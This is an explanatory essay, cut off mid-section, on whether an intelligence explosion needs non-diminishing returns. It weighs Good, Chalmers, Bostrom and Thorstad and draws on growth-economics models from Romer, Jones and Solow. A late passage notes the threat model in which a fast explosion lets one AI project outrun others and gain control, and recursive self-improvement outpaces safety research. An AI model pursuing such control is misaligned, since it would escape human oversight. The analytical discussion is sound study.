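# Does an intelligence explosion need returns that never diminish?

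## What an intelligence explosion is and what "returns" means

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that capability grows at an increasing rate. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that this process will quickly make AI far more intelligent than humans. Some writers instead use "singularity" to mean an acceleration of economic growth, and either could happen without the other.

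The idea of an intelligence explosion dates from the 1960s, and for decades people discussed it mostly outside universities, in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. It is now a practical matter. AI companies use AI to help write the code of new AI systems, and according to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), they increasingly talk about having each system design and build its successor. Sceptics reply that almost all research runs into diminishing returns, and that AI research will too. The strength of that reply depends on what "returns" means, because the word has two different meanings in this dispute.

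### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good described an early version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a small further increase in cost would get them to "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected explosive progress in science to follow, though he defined "explosive" fairly modestly in a note, as far faster than any science had moved before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

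The most widely cited version came three years later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) added the step that makes this a loop. He reasoned that if people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it can design something beyond anything people could design, and therefore something beyond itself.

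This argument doesn't specify the size of the steps or the time between them. "Better" might mean one percent better, and the next round might take a month or a decade. If each machine beats its predecessor by half the previous margin, every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first step. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on self-improving AI, similarly cautions that experimental gains over a few generations do not establish sustained acceleration, and that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next. To show that a self-improvement loop leads to an explosion, one has to specify what is growing and how strongly each gain contributes to the next.

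### Three quantities that might explode

Good's argument and most of the philosophical debate since are about growth in intelligence. Thorstad finds in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that most advocates picture a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. But there is no agreed scale of intelligence, so it is unclear what "a thousand times more intelligent" would mean. The choice of scale also changes the shape of the growth curve. In chess, every extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly when measured by rating and exponentially when measured by odds.

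*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a starker example, in which performance is measured by the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. A system that fails at one task in ten gets through about ten tasks per failure. A system that fails at one in a thousand gets through about a thousand, and for a system that never fails the average time is infinite. Over the same range, the share of tasks done correctly, which is the other obvious measure, rises from 90 percent to 100 percent.

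The efficiency of AI software is the amount of work that a given stock of computer chips can do. If programmers halve the computing that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Much recent modelling tracks efficiency because it is easier to define than intelligence, and Ord says the result is properly called an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". Ord considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. Still, a million copies of a mediocre researcher would not obviously match a genius. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check automatically. Where no such check exists, even unlimited efficiency might leave a system worse than a person.

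Economic output is even less closely tied to software efficiency. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that each of us has 100 million times as many transistors on the desk as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. US growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, including through the computer age. An explosion in the efficiency of AI software could likewise have little effect on output for some time. Growth could also accelerate without superintelligence. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence speeds up growth, and that would only require large numbers of machines that match people at their tasks.

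### The loop exponent and the types of growth

One short equation covers the main ways in which any of these quantities might grow:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of the quantity, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The loop exponent, p, measures how strongly the current level affects the speed, counting all feedbacks. When A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^p, so it stays the same at p = 0, doubles at p = 1, and quadruples at p = 2.

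Doubling times follow from this. After A has doubled, the next doubling has twice as much ground to cover, and A covers it 2^p times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes one year in every case:

| p | Type of growth | Length of the first four doublings (years) | Time to grow 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,023 years |
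| 0.5 | Faster than linear, slower than exponential | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 | about 75 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | about 3.3 years |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | just under 2 years |

Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, as with money at compound interest. Above 1, growth is super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. In this equation it is also hyperbolic, meaning that the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. In the bottom row, the doublings take one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, which adds up to two years, and at that date A is infinite.

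The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used this pattern in 1985, in what Chalmers calls the "speed explosion". Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and AI does the designing. The first doubling takes two years and makes the designers twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the series reaches its limit after four years. This is the p = 2 row with a slower start. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a model of the same kind in which, by Thorstad's account, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

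In exponential growth, the yearly increments get larger while the percentage rate stays constant. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years, it would take twenty. Most authors use "explosion" to mean something faster than exponential growth, which is why the case of p above 1 gets most of the attention.

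Hardly anyone expects a literal infinity, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models does. The usual view is that a hyperbola might fit well for some period, perhaps a very important one, before some other pattern takes over. The standard warning is from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and got an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

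The threshold at 1 also makes less difference over a limited range than it appears to in the table. If the first doubling again takes one year, the 1,024-fold rise takes about 13.9 years with p = 0.9 and 7.5 years with p = 1.1, against 10 years for the plain exponential. These times differ by less than a factor of two, even though the p = 1.1 curve goes to infinity in the fifteenth year and each doubling on the p = 0.9 curve takes longer than the last. This complicates any attempt to settle the matter by measuring p, since measurements of AI capability are rough. A p below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either, because how long it takes depends on k as well, and on how far the process has to run before it matters.

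### Two meanings of "diminishing returns"

Most people who bring up diminishing returns mean that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and the ones that remain are warier and swim deeper. In one of his examples, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Economists express this with a difficulty parameter, β. When β is above 0, research productivity (the proportional improvement in technology per unit of research effort) falls as technology advances. A separate parameter, λ, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work.

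The other meaning concerns the whole loop, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI is then used to make further improvements. Returns in this sense depend on whether the speed of progress rises by at least the same proportion as the AI improved. If a 10 percent better system raises the speed of progress by less than 10 percent, returns diminish, each doubling takes longer than the last, and p is below 1.

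A difficulty parameter β above 0 does not by itself imply that p is below 1. β describes what a fixed amount of research effort achieves as technology advances, but in a self-improvement loop, effort grows because better AI supplies more of it. Whether the extra effort makes up for the added difficulty depends on the size of the two effects. If the difficulty of finding ideas rises steeply enough, p does fall below 1 and the sceptic is right.

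In this equation, hyperbolic growth requires p to stay above 1, but it can continue even as ideas get harder to find. So the abundant evidence sceptics have that research has become harder is relevant to an intelligence explosion, but it isn't enough to rule one out.

### Inputs that cannot replace each other

The loop can also weaken if AI multiplies some of the many inputs to research and production while others stay scarce. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Specifically, σ is the percentage by which users shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent.

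For a baker who sells cakes, butter and margarine do much the same job, so when butter gets a little more expensive the baker switches heavily to margarine, and σ is well above 1. Flour and eggs do different jobs, so the recipe hardly changes whatever happens to their prices, and σ is close to 0. If the baker had unlimited flour but only a dozen eggs, the eggs would limit the number of cakes, and more flour wouldn't help. In the standard economic models, a milder version of this holds whenever σ is below 1. Every input is essential, and unlimited amounts of one can raise output only up to a ceiling set by the others.

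Even abundant machine thinking might speed up research only a little if other essential tasks stay slow. Computers invert matrices very quickly, as Jones observes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A bottleneck task is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits the whole process.

### Who disagrees with whom

Among philosophers, Chalmers defends a step-by-step version of Good's argument, which concludes that there will be superintelligence unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, and disputes only the growth assumptions. In 2013, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky moved the discussion towards economics by recasting Good's argument as a question about returns on "cognitive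 reinvestment", or how much thinking ability is gained by using existing thinking ability to produce more.

Economists tend to emphasize bottleneck tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026) summarize their position in the subtitle of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, "How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion". Tom Davidson and others who model the automation of AI research start from the economists' equation for research, in which ideas get harder to find, and show that p can still exceed 1. Ord accepts their algebra but thinks it makes hyperbolic growth look easier than it is, because each round of the loop takes time, and a curve can reach infinity at a finite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

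## The philosophical argument: must each gain in intelligence bring an equal next gain?

In Good's argument, each machine is better than the one that designed it, but the argument doesn't specify by how much. To get from there to superintelligence, Chalmers needed to assume that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He named this the proportionality thesis and called it the most crucial assumption in his argument. In his 2012 reply to the 26 contributions to a journal symposium on his paper, he wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the thesis, since the prospects for a full-blown singularity may largely depend on it.

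### How the thesis produces an explosion

Suppose the best human designers scored 100 on an agreed scale of intelligence, and the best machine they could build scored 110. The machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers. By the proportionality thesis, it is also at least 10 percent better at designing, so the best machine it can build will score at least 121. That machine can build one scoring 133, and so on.

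Chalmers puts this formally. Let G(x) be the level of a system x, and let G′(x) be the level of the best system that x is able to create. The thesis is that whenever a system a is more capable than a system b,

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

If people can build a system δ times as intelligent as themselves, it follows that every later system can build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself. After n generations, intelligence is at least δ^n times the human level.

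He also gives a version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. It needs one capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, and a second that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning, which rises if the first rises far enough. An explosion in programming ability would then raise scientific reasoning too. The link between the two capacities is a further assumption, and he thinks it is more likely to hold for scientific ability than for happiness.

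The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times the human level, and each generation improves on the last by 10 percent, that takes 49 generations. Chalmers explicitly allows the thesis to be restricted to a limited run of generations and to one class of AI systems, so even the classic philosophical argument doesn't need returns that never diminish.

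The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If each took a year, a steady 10 percent gain per generation would be ordinary exponential growth, with a loop exponent p of 1. To argue that the process would be fast, Chalmers adds that machines beyond the human level would probably run on hardware much faster than the brain.

His evidence for the thesis itself is brief. If anything, he expects a 10 percent increase in the relevant abilities to bring intellectual breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10 percent. As an example, he argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing's work led to the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance.

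### What happens if the gains shrink

Chalmers himself called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. In his illustration, a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. These percentages add up to 20, but the total gain is about 21 percent because each increase applies to an already improved system. From a starting score of 100, the machines score 110, then 115.5, then 118.4, but never pass about 121, which is roughly what the steady version reached with its second machine.

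Halving is a very steep decline, though. With the same first gain of 10 percent, a slower decline gives very different ceilings:

| Size of each gain relative to the one before | Highest level the process can approach |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times the starting level |
| 90% | 2.7 times |
| 95% | 7 times |
| 99% | about 17,000 times |
| 100% | no ceiling |

In the fourth row, returns diminish in every generation, yet the process still passes a hundredfold improvement after 65 generations, compared with 49 when the gains hold steady. In the second row, the improvement never reaches threefold. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish, and a critic who shows only that they diminish has established little. Without an agreed scale of intelligence, nobody can measure that rate directly.

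The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected in the symposium that a series of ever smaller improvements can converge on a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude this, because a machine only counts as the next generation if it improves on its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. This keeps the argument valid, but the only reason to expect that a machine that much better will be possible each time is the proportionality thesis.

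A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody that tests the thesis better. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests two reasons why it wouldn't happen. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain would eventually bring diminishing returns. He notes that a defender can say AI design differs on both points. The claim about capacity is fairly easy to defend, since engineers can give a machine more memory and processors. But the claim that better AI designers produce proportionally better ones is the proportionality thesis again, and the defender still has to argue for it.

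His fallback argument is that even if machines turned out to be close to the limit of intelligence, they could be faster and more numerous than people. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, which he says would be many levels beyond us, though not quite as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse. In this argument he drops the claim that intelligence itself explodes, and describes something close to the explosion in AI labour in more recent models.

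### From generations to rates of progress

The proportionality thesis concerns what a designer is able to create at all, but in practice people of the same ability achieve more with more time, more colleagues and better tools. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) took up this practical question. Mental work can go into faster computers, more computing power or better algorithms, which then supply more mental work. He wanted each side to write down its curve for the returns on this reinvestment, so that people could check which curves were already inconsistent with the historical record.

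He relied partly on human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If improving a brain became steeply harder with each step, the later step should have taken far longer. Natural selection also worked without feedback, because smarter hominids did not make it any better at improving brains. A machine that worked on its own design would have that feedback as well.

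This is evidence against a severe decline like Chalmers's halving, at least over that range. But it comes from one lineage, and it stops at the human level, where the disputed part of the curve begins. It also compares steps whose sizes nobody can measure precisely.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) offers an equation for the rate of progress. Thorstad gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

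Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Suppose the system does its own design work, and its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of change is proportional to I, so p is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², so p is 2 and growth is hyperbolic. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the rate is constant, so p is 0 and growth is linear.

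Bostrom chose the falling version, and this is where his figures of a first doubling in 7.5 months and infinity at 18 months come from. The following assumptions reproduce them. Outside designers contribute a fixed amount of effort throughout, and the clock starts when the machine's own contribution equals theirs. If intelligence is 1 at that moment, optimization power is 1 + I, and

dI/dt = aI(1 + I)

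where a sets the pace. Before the machine contributed anything, the equation was just dI/dt = aI, and Bostrom supposes that this doubled the system's capacity every 18 months. Solving the new equation shows that the climb from 1 to infinity takes (ln 2)/a, which is exactly what one doubling took under the old one. In other words, the entire explosion fits into the time that the outside designers needed for a single doubling.

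Such a result is only as reliable as its assumption about recalcitrance. Bostrom gives several reasons to expect recalcitrance to be low. For instance, engineers might quickly simplify the first computer emulation of a human brain, let a system read the entire Library of Congress, or move it to better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these things could happen but sees no reason to think the gains would be large and lasting enough. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and its benefits have been limited. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that progress might take off once a system's general reasoning is good enough to work on its own improvement. Thorstad thinks these suggestions restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis without adding evidence.

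### Who has to prove what

Thorstad's own case against the hypothesis, which *Philosophical Studies* published online in 2024, begins with the burden of proof. Advocates predict exponential or hyperbolic growth that lasts until machines exceed us in intelligence by as much as we exceed mice. Thorstad gives this claim a low prior probability, so he concludes that it needs strong evidence, and that it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that nothing yet rules it out.

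Some critics dispute Thorstad's starting point. Commenting on Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed to analyses in which economic growth over the very long run has been hyperbolic. If so, he argued, it is hardly extraordinary to predict that this pattern will roughly continue. He conceded that an explosion in output would not by itself imply one in intelligence, though he would expect the two to go together. In a discussion under Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024), Thorstad rejected that reading of history, arguing that economies have moved from slower to faster modes of growth but that growth has not accelerated within any single mode.

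Another commenter there asked what evidence, short of an actual explosion, could persuade Thorstad. His paper suggests some, such as a plausible measure of intelligence that has risen exponentially. Asking for such evidence is reasonable, but how much one needs depends heavily on how much growth the hypothesis predicts. Under Kruus's *Summary*, a reader asked why the growth had to be "sustained" when a few days of it might be enough. Thorstad replied that acceleration that soon ends produces something like the growth in world population since 1800, an impressive rise but not a break in history. The reader thought the break would come when humans stopped being the most intelligent agents, however much growth came afterwards. They disagreed about what counts as a singularity, which growth data could not settle.

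### One early point on the curve

In the same paper, Thorstad objects more specifically to the Turing example, arguing that Chalmers draws a conclusion about the whole curve from one observation from the earliest days of computing. Sceptics can agree that a small advantage in ability once produced a huge advance, but they deny that this will still be true after many rounds of improvement. Turing is also close to the most favourable example available, because he worked before anyone had used up the easy discoveries or run short of resources.

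The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design computers. If the example is only about design ability, it isn't clear that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, and one could take the computer as evidence that it was enormous. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything, so they are an odd example of a designer creating a better designer.

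I think the Turing example supports at most the first step of the loop, but the argument needs about fifty steps.

### Harder problems and more researchers

Thorstad expects the later steps to be harder because ideas get harder to find. In agriculture, for example, developed countries raised research spending by more than 60 percent after inflation between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He grants that replacing human researchers with AI systems would help a little, because machines can hold far more existing knowledge. But he thinks the difficulty comes from the problems, which stay the same whoever works on them. Even a slight decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds.

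He also has doubts because a single component that is hard to improve can hold back the whole loop, and because any path to better AI will eventually reach limits set by resources and the laws of physics.

In a blog post about the paper, Thorstad wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace of doubling must slow, even with AI doing all the research. Cotton-Barratt's main objection, made under Kruus's *Summary*, is that this doesn't follow, because the AI systems' research effort may grow faster than the difficulty. He added that the paper itself avoids this mistake.

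When another commenter later raised economic models in which growth becomes hyperbolic despite strongly diminishing returns, Thorstad answered that diminishing returns are "of course" no decisive obstacle, since one can always strengthen the other growth assumptions to compensate. Diminishing returns are one of his five reasons for scepticism, and he asks advocates for an argument strong enough to outweigh all five. The two sides therefore agree that an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, but disagree about whether anyone has good evidence that effort would outpace the growing difficulty.

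Bostrom thought that the history of computer chips supplied such evidence. He asked readers to suppose that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. A doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 adds ten times as many units as one from 100 to 200, so if both took the same effort, the effort per unit fell tenfold. Recalcitrance would then fall as 1/I. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because by a leading estimate, doubling chip capacity took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He adds that intelligence has grown more slowly than chip capacity, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, which in Bostrom's equation would make growth slower than exponential.

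The eighteen-fold figure doesn't establish that conclusion by itself, because it measures effort per doubling, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per unit. The number of transistors per chip doubled about twenty times over the period, so the last doubling added roughly a million times as many transistors as the first. It took eighteen times the effort, so the effort per transistor fell enormously. If intelligence had risen in step with transistor counts, recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense would have fallen almost as fast as he assumed, and his equation would still give hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's rebuttal therefore depends on his other point, that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware.

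### Linear progress on which scale?

Thorstad supports that point with a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. If the intelligence of computers had grown in proportion to their number of transistors, they would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he expects many readers to find implausible. If exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in intelligence, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

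In chess and Go, however, the straight line plots Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, with 400 points representing a tenfold change in the odds of winning. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 points to a program's rating, its odds rise by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten, so returns diminish. If each tenfold increase adds 400 points, the odds rise tenfold, in proportion to the computing power. Both programs trace a straight line on an Elo chart, so we cannot tell from its straightness whether returns are proportionate.

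Changing the measure can also weaken the case for an explosion. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the computer scientist Toby Walsh argued in 2016 that growth that looks exponential on one measure may look ordinary on a logarithmic one. Chalmers had already conceded that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He tried to limit the choice to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence, but intuition is a poor guide to whether one system is twice or ten times as intelligent as another.

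Thorstad invites advocates to supply a measure that rises exponentially. The odds of winning at chess do, but he could fairly ask what they have to do with designing AI. The useful measure for a self-improvement loop is how much faster research goes when a new system replaces the old one in the laboratory. Researchers can try to estimate that without agreeing on what intelligence is or how many units of it a machine has. But the results in chess, weather and protein folding, on any scale, provide very little evidence about it.

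### A weaker hypothesis

In the recent paper *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one that requires less growth. They argue that the weak version has considerably stronger support and faces much weaker objections, but is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version's growth assumptions, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of research.

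*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar verdict on the philosophical criticism. It concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly bring changes in AI capabilities that matter for safety within a short time.

The process in the table of shrinking gains that levels off at seven times its starting level would fail Thorstad's test for a singularity, which requires growth over several orders of magnitude. It could still be a very large change if it happened within a year or two. Ord counts such cases as recursive self-improvement, even when the gains quickly fizzle out. He thinks recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous because it would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and to deliberation inside the companies.

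Retreating to the weak version makes it harder to argue for catastrophe. Thorstad points out that in the best-known argument for catastrophe, the speed of the explosion is the reason one AI project could outrun everyone else and gain control. With slower growth, rival projects have time to compete and the rest of humanity has time to react. Anyone who argues for catastrophe from a modest acceleration has to show that less powerful systems, with less of a head start, could still do that much harm.

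## What growth economics says about steady and explosive growth

Economists have a similar dispute about returns. For decades they have tried to explain why rich economies grow at a fairly steady percentage rate, and in several of their models a small change to one exponent turns steady growth into explosive growth. These models describe growth in technology or output, not intelligence, and in the original versions people do all the research.

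### Machines that pay for more machines

In the simplest growth loop in economics, which involves no research, an economy invests part of its output in machines, the machines raise output, and the extra output pays for more machines. In the models that Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar published in the 1940s, output rises in strict proportion to the stock of capital, so p is 1 and growth is exponential. A country that invested a larger share of its income would grow faster permanently. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, thought this made development look too easy, because it would then be hard to explain why more poor countries had not done this.

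Robert Solow's model, from the 1950s, has diminishing returns to capital. A worker gains less from a second computer than from the first. Suppose output rises with the cube root of capital, so that p is one-third in the loop equation. Doubling capital raises output by only 26 percent. Investment also rises by 26 percent, but it adds to a stock that is twice as large, so the percentage growth rate falls.

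A country that starts to invest more therefore grows faster for some years and then falls back to its old rate, at a permanently higher level of income. In the long run, total output keeps growing only because the workforce grows and technology improves, and the model takes the pace of that improvement as given. Solow admits there is some truth in the complaint that this leaves the main factor in growth unexplained.

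### Ideas that everyone can use at once

In 1990, Paul Romer published an endogenous growth model, in which technology comes from research decisions inside the economy. The model relies on a difference between ideas and machines, which *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) illustrates with a spreadsheet. To give a million workers a computer each, manufacturers have to build a million computers, but programmers only have to write the spreadsheet program once. A second factory with the same machines and number of workers can also reuse the existing designs, so adding it doubles output. If the designs improve as well, output more than doubles.

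Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reduces the research side of Romer's model to one line:

dA/dt = δLA

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If a thousand researchers improve technology by 1 percent this year, the same number will improve it by 1 percent every year, however advanced it gets. Research productivity is constant, so β is 0, and with a fixed number of researchers p is exactly 1.

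Growth speeds up when the number of researchers rises, because doubling their number doubles the growth rate of technology. If their number rises by 1 percent a year, technology that now improves by 2 percent a year will improve by 4 percent a year after 70 years and 8 percent a year after 140. This growth is super-exponential but not hyperbolic, because technology stays finite at every date.

US research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003, enough to double it, so by Romer's equation the growth rate of technology should have doubled too. But US productivity growth has been stable or falling since the 1930s, while research effort has risen greatly. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) changed the model because of this mismatch.

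### The research equation

Jones's version adds the two parameters for duplicated work and harder ideas:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles what they discover in a year. If β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help the same number of researchers make larger absolute improvements, but not large enough to sustain the percentage growth rate. If β is above 1, even an absolute improvement of a fixed size gets harder as discoveries accumulate. Romer's equation is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0.

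Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

g = δL^λ / A^β

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction have to grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. Technology grows at g, so the bottom grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives the long-run growth rate:

g = λn / β

Suppose that λ is 1, β is 3 (Jones's rough figure for the US economy) and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year. The number of researchers then doubles every 70 years. Ideas become twice as hard to find whenever A³ doubles, which happens when A rises by 26 percent. So technology improves by 26 percent every 70 years, or a third of a percent a year.

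This is a semi-endogenous growth model, in which growth comes from research but lasts only as long as research input keeps growing. If the number of researchers is fixed, p is 1 − β, or −2 in this example, and each doubling takes eight times as long as the last. Technology that starts out improving by 1 percent a year would need 233 years for its first doubling and almost 1,900 for its second. If the number of researchers instead shrinks by 1 percent a year, technology levels off 59 percent above its starting level. Jones calls the shrinking-population case the "Empty Planet" scenario.

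Better researchers cannot easily substitute for more researchers. In one of Jones's examples, each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive. Twenty years of education bring a large gain, but only once, because the next generation, with the same twenty years, is no more productive than the last.

The equation implies growth of about a third of a percent a year, but US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year. By Jones's rough accounting, population growth explains only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent since the 1950s. A rising share of people working in research added 0.7 points, longer schooling 0.5, better use of people's talents 0.3, and higher employment 0.2. None of these last four can rise forever, so he expects growth to slow a great deal unless something else replaces them, and he mentions AI as one candidate.

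If this is right, a century of steady growth can be a long transition to a much lower rate. The length of the transition depends mostly on β. Jones considers technology that starts out growing at 2 percent a year and has a long-run rate of 1 percent. He calculates that closing half the gap between the two rates would take 14 years if β is 3, but 203 years if β is 0.2, his figure for computer chips.

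### The knife edge

With a fixed number of researchers, Romer's model produces steady growth only if β is exactly 0, which economists call a knife-edge assumption. If β is slightly above 0, growth slows forever, and if it is slightly below 0, growth is hyperbolic.

Solow's 1994 article raises the objection to a related group of models, in which returns to capital are constant and "capital" includes skills and knowledge. Robert Lucas had already pointed out that slightly diminishing returns would end permanent growth in such a model. Solow worked out what happens if returns are slightly increasing.

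He supposed that output equals capital raised to the power 1.05, so that 20 percent more capital yields a little over 21 percent more output. Economists might not even be able to detect such a small departure from proportionality. If the economy invests a tenth of its output, and its capital starts out equal to one year's output, then

dK/dt = 0.1 × K^1.05

and capital and output both become infinite after 1/(0.1 × 0.05) years, which is 200 years. The following table compares this economy with two others that differ only in the exponent. It shows capital as a multiple of its starting level.

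| Years | Exponent 0.95 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| 50 | 87 | 148 | 315 |
| 100 | 3,300 | 22,000 | 1 million |
| 200 | 1 million | 485 million | infinite |

After 20 years, these economies would be hard to tell apart. It doesn't help to say that the infinity might be a million years away, because the exponent would then have to be 1.00001 or less. Solow wrote that "you would have to believe in the tooth fairy" to expect exactly constant returns.

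He was criticizing a theory of steady growth, and he warned against taking the 200 years literally. But his argument also matters for an intelligence explosion. Unless something holds the exponent at exactly 1, a process that feeds on itself will probably speed up or slow down, so steady exponential growth is the special case that needs explaining.

Jones's equation gives steady growth for any β above 0, as long as the number of researchers grows steadily. The knife-edge condition then applies to people instead of ideas, because population has to grow in exact proportion to its own size. Jones defends this condition by arguing that people, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. He sees no similar reason for new ideas to arrive in exact proportion to old ones.

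Other economists tried to get steady growth without relying on population. In their models, a larger population develops more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. Jones's 1998 review shows that these models produce steady growth only if two exponents equal exactly 1. If neither equals 1, growth either explodes or settles at a rate proportional to population growth.

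An explosion is therefore mathematically possible in standard growth theory, and the dispute is over the parameter values and the range in which the equations hold. Theory alone can't easily settle either question. Solow noted that if each innovation raises productivity by a certain percentage, more research spending means permanently faster growth, but if each adds a fixed amount, more spending produces only a one-time jump in productivity. He didn't know which was closer to the truth, and he complained that theorists who choose the stronger assumption are assuming the stronger conclusion. The same complaint applies to anyone who gets an explosion by choosing an exponent that produces one.

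Whether growth models with AI predict explosive growth depends heavily on their assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, find that standard models generally predict explosive growth if AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. They caution that this extrapolates the models beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, assume that tasks combine differently and get steady growth even when production is almost fully automated.

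### When more output meant more people

In Jones's equation, population growth comes from outside the model. For most of history, population growth probably depended on technology. When most people live near subsistence, better farming feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. Kremer (1993) modeled this loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

Kremer assumes that the amount of land is fixed and that population grows until income per person is back at subsistence, so technology alone determines how many people there are. He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population, N, and so is the growth rate of population itself:

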